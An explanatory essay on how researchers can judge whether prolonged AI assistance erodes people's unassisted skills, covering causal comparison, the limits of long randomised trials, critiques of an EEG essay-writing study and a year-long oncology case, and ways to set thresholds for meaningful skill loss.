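# Judging whether prolonged AI use weakens people's skills when long trials are impractical

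## What has to be judged, and why long trials are hard to run

People now use AI systems to draft text, write code, read medical images and work through problems that they once handled alone. Researchers in medicine, education, psychology and software engineering have begun to ask whether months or years of this help change what people can do without it. Their main measure is *unassisted performance*, meaning how well a person does a task with the AI switched off. A loss of unassisted performance could be small, build up slowly and go unnoticed while the person uses AI, because their joint work is still good. In Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, the information scientist Kevin Crowston describes such people as "basically borrowing skills from the AI". A trial lasting several years would test for this loss directly, but hardly anyone can run one, and hospitals, schools and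 employers have to decide what to do in the meantime.

A software engineer with ten years' experience might have used an AI coding assistant every working day for the last two. She describes the change she wants and the assistant writes it. When the program breaks, she pastes in the error message and the assistant proposes a fix. If the assistant is down when a fault stops customers from paying, she has to find the fault herself.

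AI outages have become more common. The analytics firm Ookla counted the days on which an AI service drew more than ten times its usual number of problem reports from US users. Across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, it found 51 such service-days in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier, though a single service accounted for 39 of the 51 (Advanced Television, *AI risk surface has shifted*, 2026). Some people lose a tool permanently, or have it only some of the time. Scientific American describes accountants who lost an automated (non-AI) system after more than a decade of use, and endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the body with a flexible probe, who had AI help only on some days.

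### Four terms that are easy to confuse

If the engineer could once trace a fault like this in an hour and now cannot, because she has hardly done it for two years, she has undergone *deskilling*, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. *Ontological deskilling*, a paper on doctors' expertise, gives the usual explanation. People who delegate a task lose the repetition and correction that maintained their skill, and their job shifts from doing the work to supervising it.

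Her colleague at the next desk came straight from university in the month the assistant arrived. He cannot find the fault either, because the AI did the work that would have taught him how. This is *failure to form a skill*, rather than the loss of one. Medical writers often call it "never-skilling", and the review *AI-induced deskilling in medicine* uses "upskilling inhibition". A test before and after the two years would show the engineer's decline but not her colleague's problem, because he probably knows more than he did when he started, though less than he would have learned by fixing his own errors. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* cites a 2026 article in Nature Medicine for another variant, "mis-skilling", in which a trainee accepts an AI error and remembers it as fact.

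*Cognitive offloading* means handing mental work to a tool. The engineer does it each time she pastes in an error message or writes a shopping list. The term doesn't imply harm. She may still debug by hand often enough to keep her skills, or spend the time she saves on harder problems. A survey showing that people offload a great deal is therefore weak evidence of what they can still do alone.

The effects described so far appear once the assistant is gone, whereas *automation bias* occurs while it is in use. For example, the engineer accepts a wrong repair from the assistant even though her own reading of the code contradicts it. *Perineural invasion in solid tumors*, a review that covers AI in cancer pathology, defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on automated systems and discount contradictory information. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position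 paper of the European Society for Organ Transplantation, puts the risk higher for less experienced clinicians and for people under time pressure. The engineer could have made this mistake in her first week with the assistant, before any skill had time to fade, so a study showing that people accept bad suggestions does not show that they have lost a skill. Still, each problem can make the other worse. An engineer who has forgotten how to trace a fault, for instance, is also less able to see that the assistant has traced it wrongly.

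### What a causal claim compares

To say that the assistant weakened the engineer's debugging is to compare two versions of one person. In one version she spends two years with the assistant. In the other she spends the same two years, in the same job, without it. The *exposure* is the kind, amount and duration of AI use, and the outcome is her score on a debugging test with the AI switched off. Write Y(1) for the score she would get after the exposure and Y(0) for the score she would get without it. The effect on her is

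Y(1) − Y(0).

If she would score 66 with the exposure and 70 without it, the effect is a loss of four points. But she will either have the exposure or not, so only one of those scores will ever exist. This is why *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, a paper on causal reasoning in epidemiology, states that "a causal effect can never be seen". Her score from two years ago is a poor substitute for the missing one, because she has also grown older, gained experience and moved to a different part of the code since then.

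Researchers therefore estimate the average effect across groups rather than the effect on each individual. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022) explain in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* that this works when the exposed and unexposed groups would have had the same average outcomes under the same exposure. Researchers can then use the unexposed group's average outcome to estimate what the exposed group's would have been without the exposure.

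When people choose for themselves whether to use AI, they rarely sort into groups like that. Suppose a firm has 200 engineers. A hundred enjoy debugging and would score 80 on the test, a hundred dislike it and would score 60, and the assistant has no effect on anyone's skill. If 80 of the engineers who dislike debugging use the assistant and only 20 of those who enjoy it do, the users average 64 and the non-users 76, a 12-point gap that the assistant did not cause. Liking for debugging is a *confounder* because it affects both who uses the AI and how well they score.

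Confounding can hide a harm just as easily. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), early adopters tend to be more technically skilled or motivated. Suppose the numbers are reversed, so that 80 keen engineers and 20 reluctant ones take up the assistant, and it lowers every user's score by five points. Users now average 71 and non-users 64, so the assistant appears to help even though it made every user worse.

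A *randomised trial* deals with this by choosing at random who gets the AI. Each group then has about half the keen engineers and half the reluctant ones. Age, sleep, ambition and every other trait are also split about evenly, including those nobody recorded. The groups still differ somewhat by chance, but these differences shrink as the groups get larger.

Studies use different tests, so researchers often convert the gap between groups into a *standardised effect*, d, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, a measure of how much people vary. A gap of three points on a test with a standard deviation of 15 gives d = 0.2. If scores follow a bell curve, a person picked at random from the better group beats one from the worse group about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no difference. Textbooks label 0.2 small, 0.5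 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls these values arbitrary and points out that an intervention that reliably reduced suicides with d = 0.1 would matter a great deal.

### Why a trial lasting years is hard to run

To settle the engineer's case, a trial would randomly assign 800 engineers to work with or without AI for three years, then switch the AI off and give everyone the same faults to find. A trial of that size has roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a loss of d = 0.2 at the conventional 5 per cent threshold. It would be large for this field. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who study how access to AI changes human performance, nearly always with randomised trials. The median study discussed in the interviews had 110 participants.

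The first problem is recruiting participants. In August 2025, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, began a study in which software developers listed tasks they planned to do and were randomly told which ones they could use AI for. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers told METR that they were holding back some tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one completed none of their assigned no-AI tasks. This study required developers to give up AI only for individual tasks, but a trial of lasting skill would have to assign each person to work with or without AI for years. METR expects more refusals under that design. The remaining volunteers would likely be those who rely on AI least, so their results would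 be a poor guide to its effects on everyone else.

The comparison group also has to stay away from AI. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed contrasted this with a drug trial, where someone who does not receive the drug probably cannot get it. AI tools are easy to open in a browser, and colleagues pass on what they learn from them. Even the meaning of "without AI" is unclear for a programmer whose editor was completing lines of code long before chatbots arrived.

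Cheating of this kind can greatly increase the number of people a trial needs. Suppose 40 per cent of the comparison group use AI anyway and 10 per cent of the AI group never take it up. The groups then differ in exposure by 50 percentage points instead of 100, so a true loss of d = 0.2 shows up as about 0.1. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so halving the effect means recruiting 3,200 engineers instead of 800. The interviewees' remedies included restricted laptops, blocked websites and an amnesty for participants who admit to cheating. These are workable for an afternoon or perhaps a month, but it is hard to imagine an employer accepting them for three years.

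Participants also drop out. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of randomised trials, includes a study in which 15 of 125 medical students withdrew, even though it required only one week of participation. Dropout distorts the results most when it differs between the groups. If the engineers who struggle most without AI quit the comparison group, those who remain will be unusually able, and the AI users will look deskilled by comparison even if they have lost no skill.

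A drug trial can use an identical-looking placebo, but people who use a chatbot for three years know they are using it, so their expectations affect the result. An engineer who believes that AI has weakened her thinking may give up sooner on the final test, and one in the comparison group may practise in the evenings to prove a point. Researchers can guard against biased marking by not telling the graders who was in which group, but this doesn't change what the participants believe.

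The AI also changes during a long trial. One interviewee, who was planning a cybersecurity study, found that the same model had started refusing far more requests, and warned that a three-month study with an unnoticed update would be "comparing apples and oranges". Paskov and colleagues distinguish updates by how they reach participants. If an update reaches everyone at once, the groups can still be compared, but the trial then measures the effect of a changing system over a period rather than the effect of any particular model. If it reaches some participants earlier than others, people in the same group no longer get the same treatment. Researchers could ask the developer to freeze a version for them, as several interviewees proposed. But over three years, that would leave participants using a product that the rest of their profession had abandoned.

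A long trial may also be unfair to the people in it. Engineers without the assistant may fall behind colleagues who have it, and in medicine a patient may go without a tool that helps the doctor. Meanwhile, the people assigned to use AI would be exposed to something the trial's designers suspect is harmful. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends offering AI to the comparison group once the study ends. This is fair to that group, but it leaves no unexposed group to follow for longer. The same guidelines warn that some harms of AI may emerge only after sustained use or after the tool is taken away.

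Researchers could more easily use the delays that companies create anyway. A firm that cannot give a new tool to everyone on the same day could randomize the order in which departments get it, and one interviewee thought researchers had neglected this opportunity. This avoids much of the reluctance and some of the ethical problems. But the comparison lasts only until the last department gets the tool, and few firms will spread a rollout over several years.

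Researchers have still run randomised trials lasting weeks or a semester, and *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites a two-year school experiment by Oreopoulos and Low with Khanmigo, an AI tutor. But a tutor in school lessons is very different from an assistant that does much of an adult's daily work, and trials of that kind of use lasting years are lacking. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of generative AI and human competence, notes that most experimental evidence comes from short tasks, educational settings or single occupations, and that what people do just after losing the tool may not reflect a durable change. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still described the long-term evidence on lasting cognitive change as limited, and irreversible decline as an open question.

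### What is left to judge from

Someone who has to reach a view about the engineer now can draw on three kinds of evidence. Randomised trials make the fairest comparison but stop too early. An effect found after six weeks may fade as people adjust, or it may grow, and the trial ends before researchers can find out which.

An *observational study* compares people or periods without assigning the exposure. It can cover years of real work and thousands of people at modest cost, and for slow changes it is often the only human evidence. But without random assignment, keen engineers tend to use AI more than reluctant ones, and the researcher has to work out afterwards how much of the skill gap between them already existed.

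In animal experiments, researchers can randomly assign rats to different living conditions, maintain those conditions for most of the rats' lives and then examine their brains. But rats can't use chatbots, so the experimenter has to choose a stand-in, such as a cage with less to explore, and the reader has to judge how far the result applies to people using AI at work. Such findings are *indirect evidence*, a term that also covers results from a different technology, population or timescale from the one in question.

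## Stating the claim and choosing what to measure

To test the claim that AI makes people worse at thinking, researchers must first specify which people, what use of AI and what kind of thinking they mean. Their own versions of the claim can be almost as broad. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI systems degrades the mental abilities people need to supervise those systems. Their evidence includes an experiment on students writing essays and a year-long study of cancer specialists. The two studies cover different people and tools and very different amounts of use, and neither tested how well anyone catches an AI's mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues may still be right, but their claim needs to be more specific before anyone can judge how far either study supports it.

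### Turning a slogan into a question

A testable claim specifies five things: who uses the AI, how they use it and for how long, what the comparison is, which outcome counts, and how long after removing the AI to measure it. Medical researchers structure questions about treatments similarly. For example, the user could be an engineer with ten years' experience who has worked with AI assistance for two years.

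A claim about "people" would group her with her colleague who started work the month the assistant arrived. He may not have the skill she could lose, so an average over both would describe neither of them. The example will therefore cover only engineers who had at least five years' experience before they adopted an assistant.

"Using AI" here means that an AI assistant has written most of an engineer's code for two years. The phrase could otherwise mean anything from asking a chatbot one question a week to letting it write every change to a program.

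The comparison group is easy to leave out of the claim, but it can change the answer. An employer considering a ban on AI assistants wants to know how engineers who use them compare with engineers who have no AI. An employer who would never ban them learns more by comparing engineers who always use the assistant with engineers who use it but repair one fault a week by hand. The example assumes the employer is considering a ban, so the comparison group has no AI but keeps search engines and manuals, which a ban would leave in place.

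"Thinking" has to be defined as something an examiner can score. For example, the examiner could plant ten faults in a program and count how many an engineer repairs in two hours without AI.

The remaining choice is when to test. On her first morning without the assistant, the engineer may struggle to remember commands she has not typed in months. If she recovers within a week, the loss matters during an outage but hardly at all if she moves to a firm that doesn't allow AI. Testing her on the first day and again after four weeks of work without AI would cover both situations.

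The finished question is long:

> Software engineers with at least five years' experience adopt an AI assistant and let it write most of their code for two years. Do they then repair fewer planted faults in two hours with the AI off than they would have after two years in the same kind of job with search engines but no AI? They take the test on their first day without the assistant and again after four weeks.

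An employer could not use a "no" to draw conclusions about new graduates or doctors. It would not settle Mitchell and colleagues' claim either, because their claim is about how well people supervise AI. To test that, the examiner would leave the assistant on, plant errors in its work and count how many the engineer catches.

### Four explanations of a lower score

Suppose engineers who worked without AI repair eight faults out of ten, while the engineer and her new colleague each repair five. At least four things could explain the gap, and they call for different remedies.

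An engineer who uses an AI assistant may have lost a skill. If she repaired eight faults in a test before she had the assistant, that score would help to show the loss, because it shows she once had the ability. A colleague who trained with AI may never have formed the skill, and he has no earlier score to use. The useful comparison for him is with engineers who had equally long careers but trained without AI.

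A period of practice without AI also helps separate these two cases. People usually relearn a lapsed skill faster than they first learned it. After four weeks of debugging by hand, the engineer might be back to eight while her colleague has reached only six and needs teaching. But almost everyone does better on a second test, so the examiner should use new faults and retest the comparison group too.

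Lower motivation could also explain her score of five out of ten. After two years of instant answers, an hour of reading error logs may feel tedious, so she may give up on problems she could solve. To test this, the examiner can offer a bonus for each repair. If her score jumps to eight the same afternoon, she still had the skill. The examiner should offer the bonus before the four weeks of practice, because practice can also restore her interest.

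Her attention may also have moved to other parts of the job. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, call this "skill reallocation". They were responding to a study in which doctors found fewer bowel growths without AI after they got used to working with it. They suggest that when software reliably marks suspicious spots, doctors may scan each image less closely and put more effort into exposing the whole bowel lining and judging which growths matter. A test of spotting alone would show only the decline. To detect reallocation, researchers have to score the other parts of the job and check whether simply telling doctors to watch for growths restores their old detection score.

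Van de Sande and colleagues consider reallocation unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities that people need when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading. This is a large exception, because those are the situations when unassisted performance matters. They suggest that hospitals audit performance with AI and without it as two separate indicators, which is sound practice whichever explanation is correct.

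These explanations can also be true together, and the job itself may have changed. *Ontological deskilling* describes doctors who recognise the established disease categories as well as ever, but whose skill no longer fits because molecular medicine has regrouped the patients. If the engineer's employer has rebuilt its software in the past two years, she could do worse on today's program than on the old one without having lost any skill. A comparison group that faces the same new program guards against mistaking a changed job for lost skill.

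### What each kind of outcome can show

A *surrogate outcome* is a measurement that stands in for the *real outcome*, the result people care about, such as how long customers cannot pay or whether a patient develops cancer. Surrogates are usually used because they are quicker or cheaper to obtain, but they can mislead badly. In the 1980s doctors prescribed certain drugs to heart-attack patients because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which predict death. A randomised trial then found that patients taking the drugs died more often than patients on a placebo.

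| Outcome | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the AI off | Whether someone can do the task alone that day | Why the score is low, or whether it will stay low |
| Delayed test with the AI off | Whether a gain or loss has lasted | What the person practised in the meantime |
| Error detection | How often someone catches the AI's mistakes | Whether a miss reflects lost skill or misplaced trust |
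| Real outcomes | Whether anyone comes to harm | How much the person, the AI and other causes each contributed |
| Self-reports | What people notice, and how hard they felt they worked | How well they can perform |
| Brain measures | How brain activity differs during a task | Whether the person can do the task later |

Even the test with ten planted faults is a surrogate, because the employer fears a long outage, but the two are closely linked. The adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one precancerous growth, is also a surrogate, for preventing cancer. A brain measure is much less direct. For reduced brain activity during AI use to indicate longer outages, it would have to reflect less mental work, that reduction would have to weaken the skill, and the weaker skill would have to slow repairs.

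Measuring only real outcomes can hide a loss of skill for years. If the assistant is nearly always available, customers will see fast repairs whether or not the engineer could manage alone. Serious outages are also rare, so a firm would need data on a great many engineers to see a difference.

Delayed tests are valuable because an immediate score mixes what people have learned with what they remember from ten minutes ago. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their AI use, cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent far less time on the kinds of problem that AI could easily solve. The analysis also found a lasting negative effect on their scores in later retention tests, which were supervised and so presumably taken without AI. Without those tests, the drop in time might have meant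 only that students were finishing their homework faster.

Error detection alone is a weak measure of skill. If the engineer misses a fault in the assistant's repair, she may be unable to see it or may not have looked. To help distinguish the two, the examiner can give her similar faulty code without saying that an AI wrote it or vouching for it. If she finds the fault in that code, automation bias is the more likely explanation for her earlier miss.

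Self-reports are the easiest measure to collect. Georgiou (2025), in *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers*, randomly assigned participants to write an argumentative text with or without ChatGPT, then gave them a questionnaire on mental effort, attention, deep processing and strategic thinking. The ChatGPT group reported significantly lower engagement. Because assignment was random, it is reasonable to attribute the difference to ChatGPT, but the questionnaire only measured how people described their engagement in one task. Someone who hands over part of the writing can be expected to report less effort, and may still write just as well without ChatGPT the next day.

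### The MIT essay-writing study

The best-known brain evidence comes from *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025). The study assigned 54 participants to three groups of 18. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, one could use a search engine, and one had no tools. The study ran for four months, and everyone completed three sessions in the same group. In a fourth session, 18 of them switched, with those from the ChatGPT group writing without help and those from the no-tools group writing with ChatGPT.

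Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, a news report reprinted from Nature, adds that the participants came from five universities in the Boston area and had 20 minutes to write each essay, on questions like those in American college entrance tests. The ChatGPT group had therefore spent about an hour writing with the tool before the switch, far less than the engineer's two years.

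Participants wore caps that recorded an electroencephalogram (EEG), which measures tiny voltage changes at the scalp. The researchers used these recordings to estimate *connectivity*, meaning how strongly activity at one electrode is statistically linked to activity at another. Connectivity was strongest in the group without tools, intermediate in the search group and weakest in the ChatGPT group. ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. Kosmyna and colleagues call the possible long-term harm "cognitive debt".

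Connectivity in the first three sessions cannot show a lasting loss of skill, because the ChatGPT group still had ChatGPT. Electrodes on the legs would pick up less activity in someone riding a lift than in someone climbing stairs, but that would not mean the rider's legs had weakened. More connectivity is not always better, either. Kosmyna told Nature that extra brain activity might mean deeper engagement, but also inefficient thinking or overload. The quoting result has a similar weakness, since people may fail to remember a sentence simply because they did not write it.

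In the fourth session, the ChatGPT users wrote without the tool for the first time in the study. They showed more connectivity than before, but less than people who had worked without tools from the start. This is the study's most relevant finding on deskilling, but it has several other explanations. The comparison group had already practised writing unaided three times. The ChatGPT users were also returning to a topic they had written about before, which may draw on different mental resources from a new one. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, recommend adding groups that write on a familiar topic with the same tool as before, to separate these effects.

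People who switched in the other direction, from no tools to ChatGPT, showed increased connectivity, but a tool that merely reduces mental work should have lowered it. Kosmyna suggests that the timing of AI use may matter. So few people took part in the fourth session that chance could also explain the increase.

Stanković and colleagues calculate that the study by Kosmyna and colleagues needed about 159 participants to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. At the more usual 80 per cent, it would have needed roughly 100, still nearly twice the number who took part. They also object that the researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical analyses of electrode pairs without clearly explaining how they chose them or corrected for their number. Even if there were no real differences, 1,000 uncorrected tests at the 5 per cent threshold would produce about 50 "significant" results.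 Kosmyna and colleagues reported using a correction, but Stanković and colleagues could not tell how consistently it was applied.

Other criticisms concern the results themselves. The paper contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group seems to have had more significant connections than the group without tools. The search group quoted its essays about as well as the group without tools, although one would expect "cognitive debt" to cause some impairment there too. Stanković and colleagues think that differences in attention, strategy or motivation could explain the EEG results, and they see no strong evidence that ChatGPT harmed performance itself.

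Much of the overstatement came from other people. Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025), in *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, ask journalists not to use words such as "dumb", "harm" or "brain damage", and Kosmyna has said that the study cannot address whether habitual chatbot use changes thinking in the long term. The study is reasonable evidence that writing with ChatGPT involves different mental activity from writing alone, but it provides almost no evidence on the question about the engineer.

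### A year among cancer specialists

Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) studied a far more realistic exposure in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*. They followed the first 12 months of routine use of an AI system, which they call RadPlan, at a hospital group with five sites in North America. RadPlan drafts plans for radiation treatment, which must destroy a tumour while sparing the healthy tissue around it. The 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, 8 administrators and 7 dosimetrists, who work out the dose plans. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and observed 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked.

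The system succeeded by the hospital's usual measures, with planning 15 per cent faster and the plans slightly better. But after a few months, some staff began to describe a change in themselves. One senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting." He used to sense at once when something was wrong with a complex plan, but now this happened less often. A dosimetrist who had normally drawn up three or four candidate plans by hand often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's version. She made no errors, and her plans stayed acceptable.

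We would expect acceptable plans even if her skill had faded, because RadPlan was still helping to make them. We would also expect them if she had lost no skill and had sensibly stopped producing alternatives that nobody needed.

The staff's accounts fit all four explanations of a drop. A physicist who said he had "unlearned some optimizations" was describing lost skill. The dosimetrist thought she might be skipping her "usual tinkering", which could be lower motivation or a shift of attention. Ehsan and colleagues also worry about newer dosimetrists who had never fully learned to plan by hand. Some of the staff took precautions: one made at least one plan a week without the AI, and another ran a weekly bet on what RadPlan would propose.

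By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at manual planning. Ehsan and colleagues put this under the heading "demonstrable deskilling", which overstates their evidence. The only test without the AI was an informal workshop exercise in which "a couple of dosimetrists" made a plan from scratch. They took longer than they used to, but the paper reports no earlier timings, and there was no comparison group. People who have not done a task for months may well be slow on the first attempt and recover by the fifth.

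The exposure also changed during the year. When staff raised concerns, the researchers added a display showing which colleagues had accepted or overridden the AI's suggestions, and why, so the later interviews describe RadPlan with this display added. The workshops may also have influenced participants' accounts, since participants discussed the erosion of their skills together and helped design a response.

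The clinicians' reports still have some value. Experienced people may notice a change in their own work long before it appears in hospital statistics, and a researcher who looked only at the plans would not have known to count the discarded alternatives. But people can also mistake a change of habit for a loss of ability, especially when they are anxious about being replaced. Ehsan and colleagues leave it to future studies to measure how fast skills decline and how long they take to recover.

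A hospital group about to introduce such a system could begin that work. Before the software arrives, each dosimetrist would plan ten past cases by hand. A year later, they and dosimetrists at a site still waiting for the software would each plan ten new cases of similar difficulty by hand. Graders who did not know which dosimetrists had used the software would score the plans. Repeating the test after a month of manual planning would show whether any loss of skill remained after practice.

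## Deciding in advance how large an effect would matter

Suppose the hospital group runs this test, and after a year the dosimetrists who used the software score slightly lower than those who did not. Managers who want to keep the software will tend to call the gap trivial, and staff who distrust it will call it alarming. They could avoid much of this argument by agreeing before the first test on the *smallest effect that matters*, the smallest loss that would lead anyone to act differently.

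The threshold can determine the result. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) tested whether safeguards such as a bias audit matter more to applicants when a hiring system makes more mistakes. The researchers preregistered that they would treat a change of up to five percentage points as negligible. For the bias audit, the plausible range of the change was −0.9 to 3.2 points, which counted as negligible under that limit but would not have under a limit of three points.

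*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) examined whether labelling a partner as human or AI changes how much people cooperate. The researchers set their limit at 5 tokens out of 100 and disclosed that they hadn't registered it. Their data ruled out effects larger than about 4. A limit of 5 may be sensible, but a reader can't tell whether the researchers would have chosen it if the data had ruled out only effects larger than 6.

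### Why statistical significance cannot be the threshold

A gap between two groups is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level if chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. Significance depends on the number of people as well as the size of the gap. With 20 engineers in each group, the gap has to reach about d = 0.64 to be significant. With 100,000 in each group, d = 0.01 is enough. An employer who acted only on significant results could miss a serious loss of skill in a small study and ban a useful tool over a negligible loss in a large one.

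People also misread non-significant results. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect". In almost all of them, the researchers based this conclusion on a non-significant result, which may only mean that the study was too small.

### What a loss would cost

The most useful thresholds are based on the consequences of losing a skill. For example, a hypothetical firm with 200 engineers is considering four hours of debugging practice without AI every quarter. At $75 an hour for each engineer, this would cost $240,000 a year. About 60 times a year, an engineer has to repair a serious fault while the assistant is down, and each failed repair costs the firm $100,000.

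If engineers who work without AI repair eight faults in ten, and AI use lowers this to 7.6, the firm has 2.4 extra failures a year. These cost $240,000, the same as the practice. A loss of 0.4 faults on the ten-fault test is therefore the smallest that would justify the practice, assuming that practice fully restores the skill and that the test predicts real repairs. If individual scores have a standard deviation of two faults, this loss is an effect size of d = 0.2.

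The threshold applies only to that decision. If each failure cost $200,000, half the loss of skill would justify the same practice. An email advising engineers to debug by hand now and then costs almost nothing, so a much smaller loss would justify sending it. A ban would take away everything the assistant contributes on ordinary days, so only a much larger loss could justify it.

Hospitals would have to work out how patients fare when doctors score lower on tests. For colonoscopy, they can draw on research linking doctors' detection rates to later cancers, but for many other skills they would have to guess.

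The same loss can also matter more in one setting than another. In an experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 585 participants worked on fraction problems with or without AI. After losing access to the AI, those who had used it solved 71 per cent of the test problems, compared with 77 per cent in the control group. The difference is one extra failure in about 17 problems, or roughly d = 0.17. A loss of that size would matter little in homework but a great deal for nurses working out drug doses.

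### Comparing the loss with schooling and forgetting

When nobody can say how much harm a loss of skill would do, it helps to compare the loss with effects that people already understand. The usual labels for d, under which 0.2 is small, are a poor guide. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, traces them to a handful of tightly controlled laboratory experiments, mostly on undergraduates. He collected 1,942 effects from 747 randomised trials of school programmes and found a median of 0.10. He proposes calling effects below 0.05 small, from 0.05 up to 0.20 medium, and 0.20 or more large.

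By fifth grade, at about age ten, American pupils improve by 0.4 standard deviations or less in a school year. A loss of 0.2 standard deviations would therefore equal at least half a year's progress. Kraft also cites an estimate that raising achievement by 0.2 standard deviations increases lifetime earnings by 2 per cent.

These benchmarks describe what school programmes achieve, not how much loss a school should tolerate. Kraft (2023), in *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, reports that 36 per cent of the effects were below 0.05. Because many programmes achieve so little, a loss is harder to repair. A school whose pupils lost 0.10 through AI use would need a programme at least as good as the median one to make up the loss.

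The value of d also depends on the test. According to Kraft, effects on specialised tests closely matched to what a programme taught are often two to four times as large as effects on broad state tests. Unreliable tests make d smaller, because random error adds to the spread of scores. If half the variation in scores is error, a true loss of 0.2 appears as 0.14. The firm should therefore write down its threshold in faults as well as in standard deviations. *Empirical Benchmarks for Interpreting Effect Sizes in Research* rejects any universal rule and argues that the comparison has to suit the intervention, the people and the outcome.

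Ordinary forgetting is a closer comparison for deskilling than schooling is. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combined 457 reports on skills that involve physical movement. Accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations for each month without practice, and after about six and a half months people had lost half of their training gains. At this rate, a loss of 0.2 standard deviations equals two and a half months away from the task.

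The rate varies between tasks, however. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, beginners kept about 68 per cent of their reduction in errors after a year, with an uncertainty range of 25 to 92 per cent. They dropped the needle far more often than just after training, but made no more unnecessary punctures in the tube they were stitching. A threshold based on total errors would treat these two mistakes as equally serious.

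Debugging depends little on movement, and an engineer who uses an assistant still reads code every day, so it would be wrong to multiply 0.08 by 24 months and conclude that she has lost nearly two standard deviations. The comparison is more useful for explaining a measured loss than for predicting one.

Lakens suggests that researchers with no practical grounds for a threshold use the smallest effect their study can reliably detect. This is a bad rule for judging harm. With 100 people per group, that effect is about d = 0.39, close to a full year of fifth-grade progress, and researchers with a smaller sample would dismiss even larger losses.

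### The one-IQ-point benchmark for lead

Regulators of toxic chemicals have also had to choose thresholds for cognitive loss. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) used a loss of one IQ point in its assessment of lead. It asked the University of Copenhagen to analyse data on 1,333 children from seven studies. The resulting report, *An international pooled analysis for obtaining a benchmark dose*, estimated the blood lead level associated with a one-point loss. EFSA's preferred model gave a best estimate of 18 micrograms per litre, and EFSA adopted the lower confidence limit, 12, as its reference point.

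EFSA's *Scientific Opinion on Lead in Food* (2010) chose a loss of one IQ point because it was within the range that studies could observe and could have significant consequences across a population. EFSA did not argue that a child or parent would notice the difference. It cited one study linking a one-point loss to a 4.5 per cent increase in the risk of not finishing high school, and another estimating that each point raises a worker's productivity by about 2 per cent.

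EFSA also describes one point as a 1 per cent change, but this percentage means little because the average of 100 is a convention. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so one point is about d = 0.07, a third of the firm's threshold. The corresponding amount of lead is not a safe limit. EFSA found no evidence of a harmless level of lead and declined to set a tolerable intake. The UK's Committee on Toxicity (COT) uses the same reference point. Its *Statement on the effects of lead on maternal health* calls one point a small effect and the reference point probably conservative, partly because the evidence of harm at very low exposures relies on little data from a single study.

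The economic estimates are also shaky. In EFSA's source, a 2 per cent change in productivity corresponds to 0.07 standard deviations of IQ, whereas in Kraft's, a 2 per cent change in earnings corresponds to 0.20 standard deviations of school achievement. IQ and achievement are different measures, but a threefold difference is a reason to distrust any precise conversion of test scores into money.

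The benchmark suits some claims about AI better than others. Lead exposure harms a broad ability in children, who can't choose to avoid it and get nothing in return. One IQ point would be a defensible threshold for a claim that AI permanently lowers children's general reasoning. It is too strict for a claim about an adult's debugging, where the loss may be confined to one skill, may be reversible with practice and comes with faster work.

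### Small losses across a large population

EFSA's reasoning depends on how a small average loss changes the number of people with very low or very high scores. Suppose IQ scores follow a bell curve and everyone loses three points, or 0.2 standard deviations. The average falls from 100 to 97, so a score of 70 is now 1.8 standard deviations below average instead of 2. The share of people scoring below 70 rises from about 2.3 to 3.6 per cent. In a population of a million, this is roughly 13,000 more people, an increase of more than half. The share above 130 falls from 2.3 to 1.4 per cent.

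*Synthetic Food Colors and Neurobehavioral Hazards* uses the IQ curve in this way to dispute a US Food and Drug Administration advisory committee's view that an effect of 0.18 is trivial.

The damage also depends on people's starting scores. *Social Ecology of Children's Vulnerability to Environmental Pollutants* reports that average scores in disadvantaged communities are typically about 15 points lower, so the same loss pushes more children below 70. With an average of 85, a three-point loss would raise the share of children below 70 from about 16 to 21 per cent.

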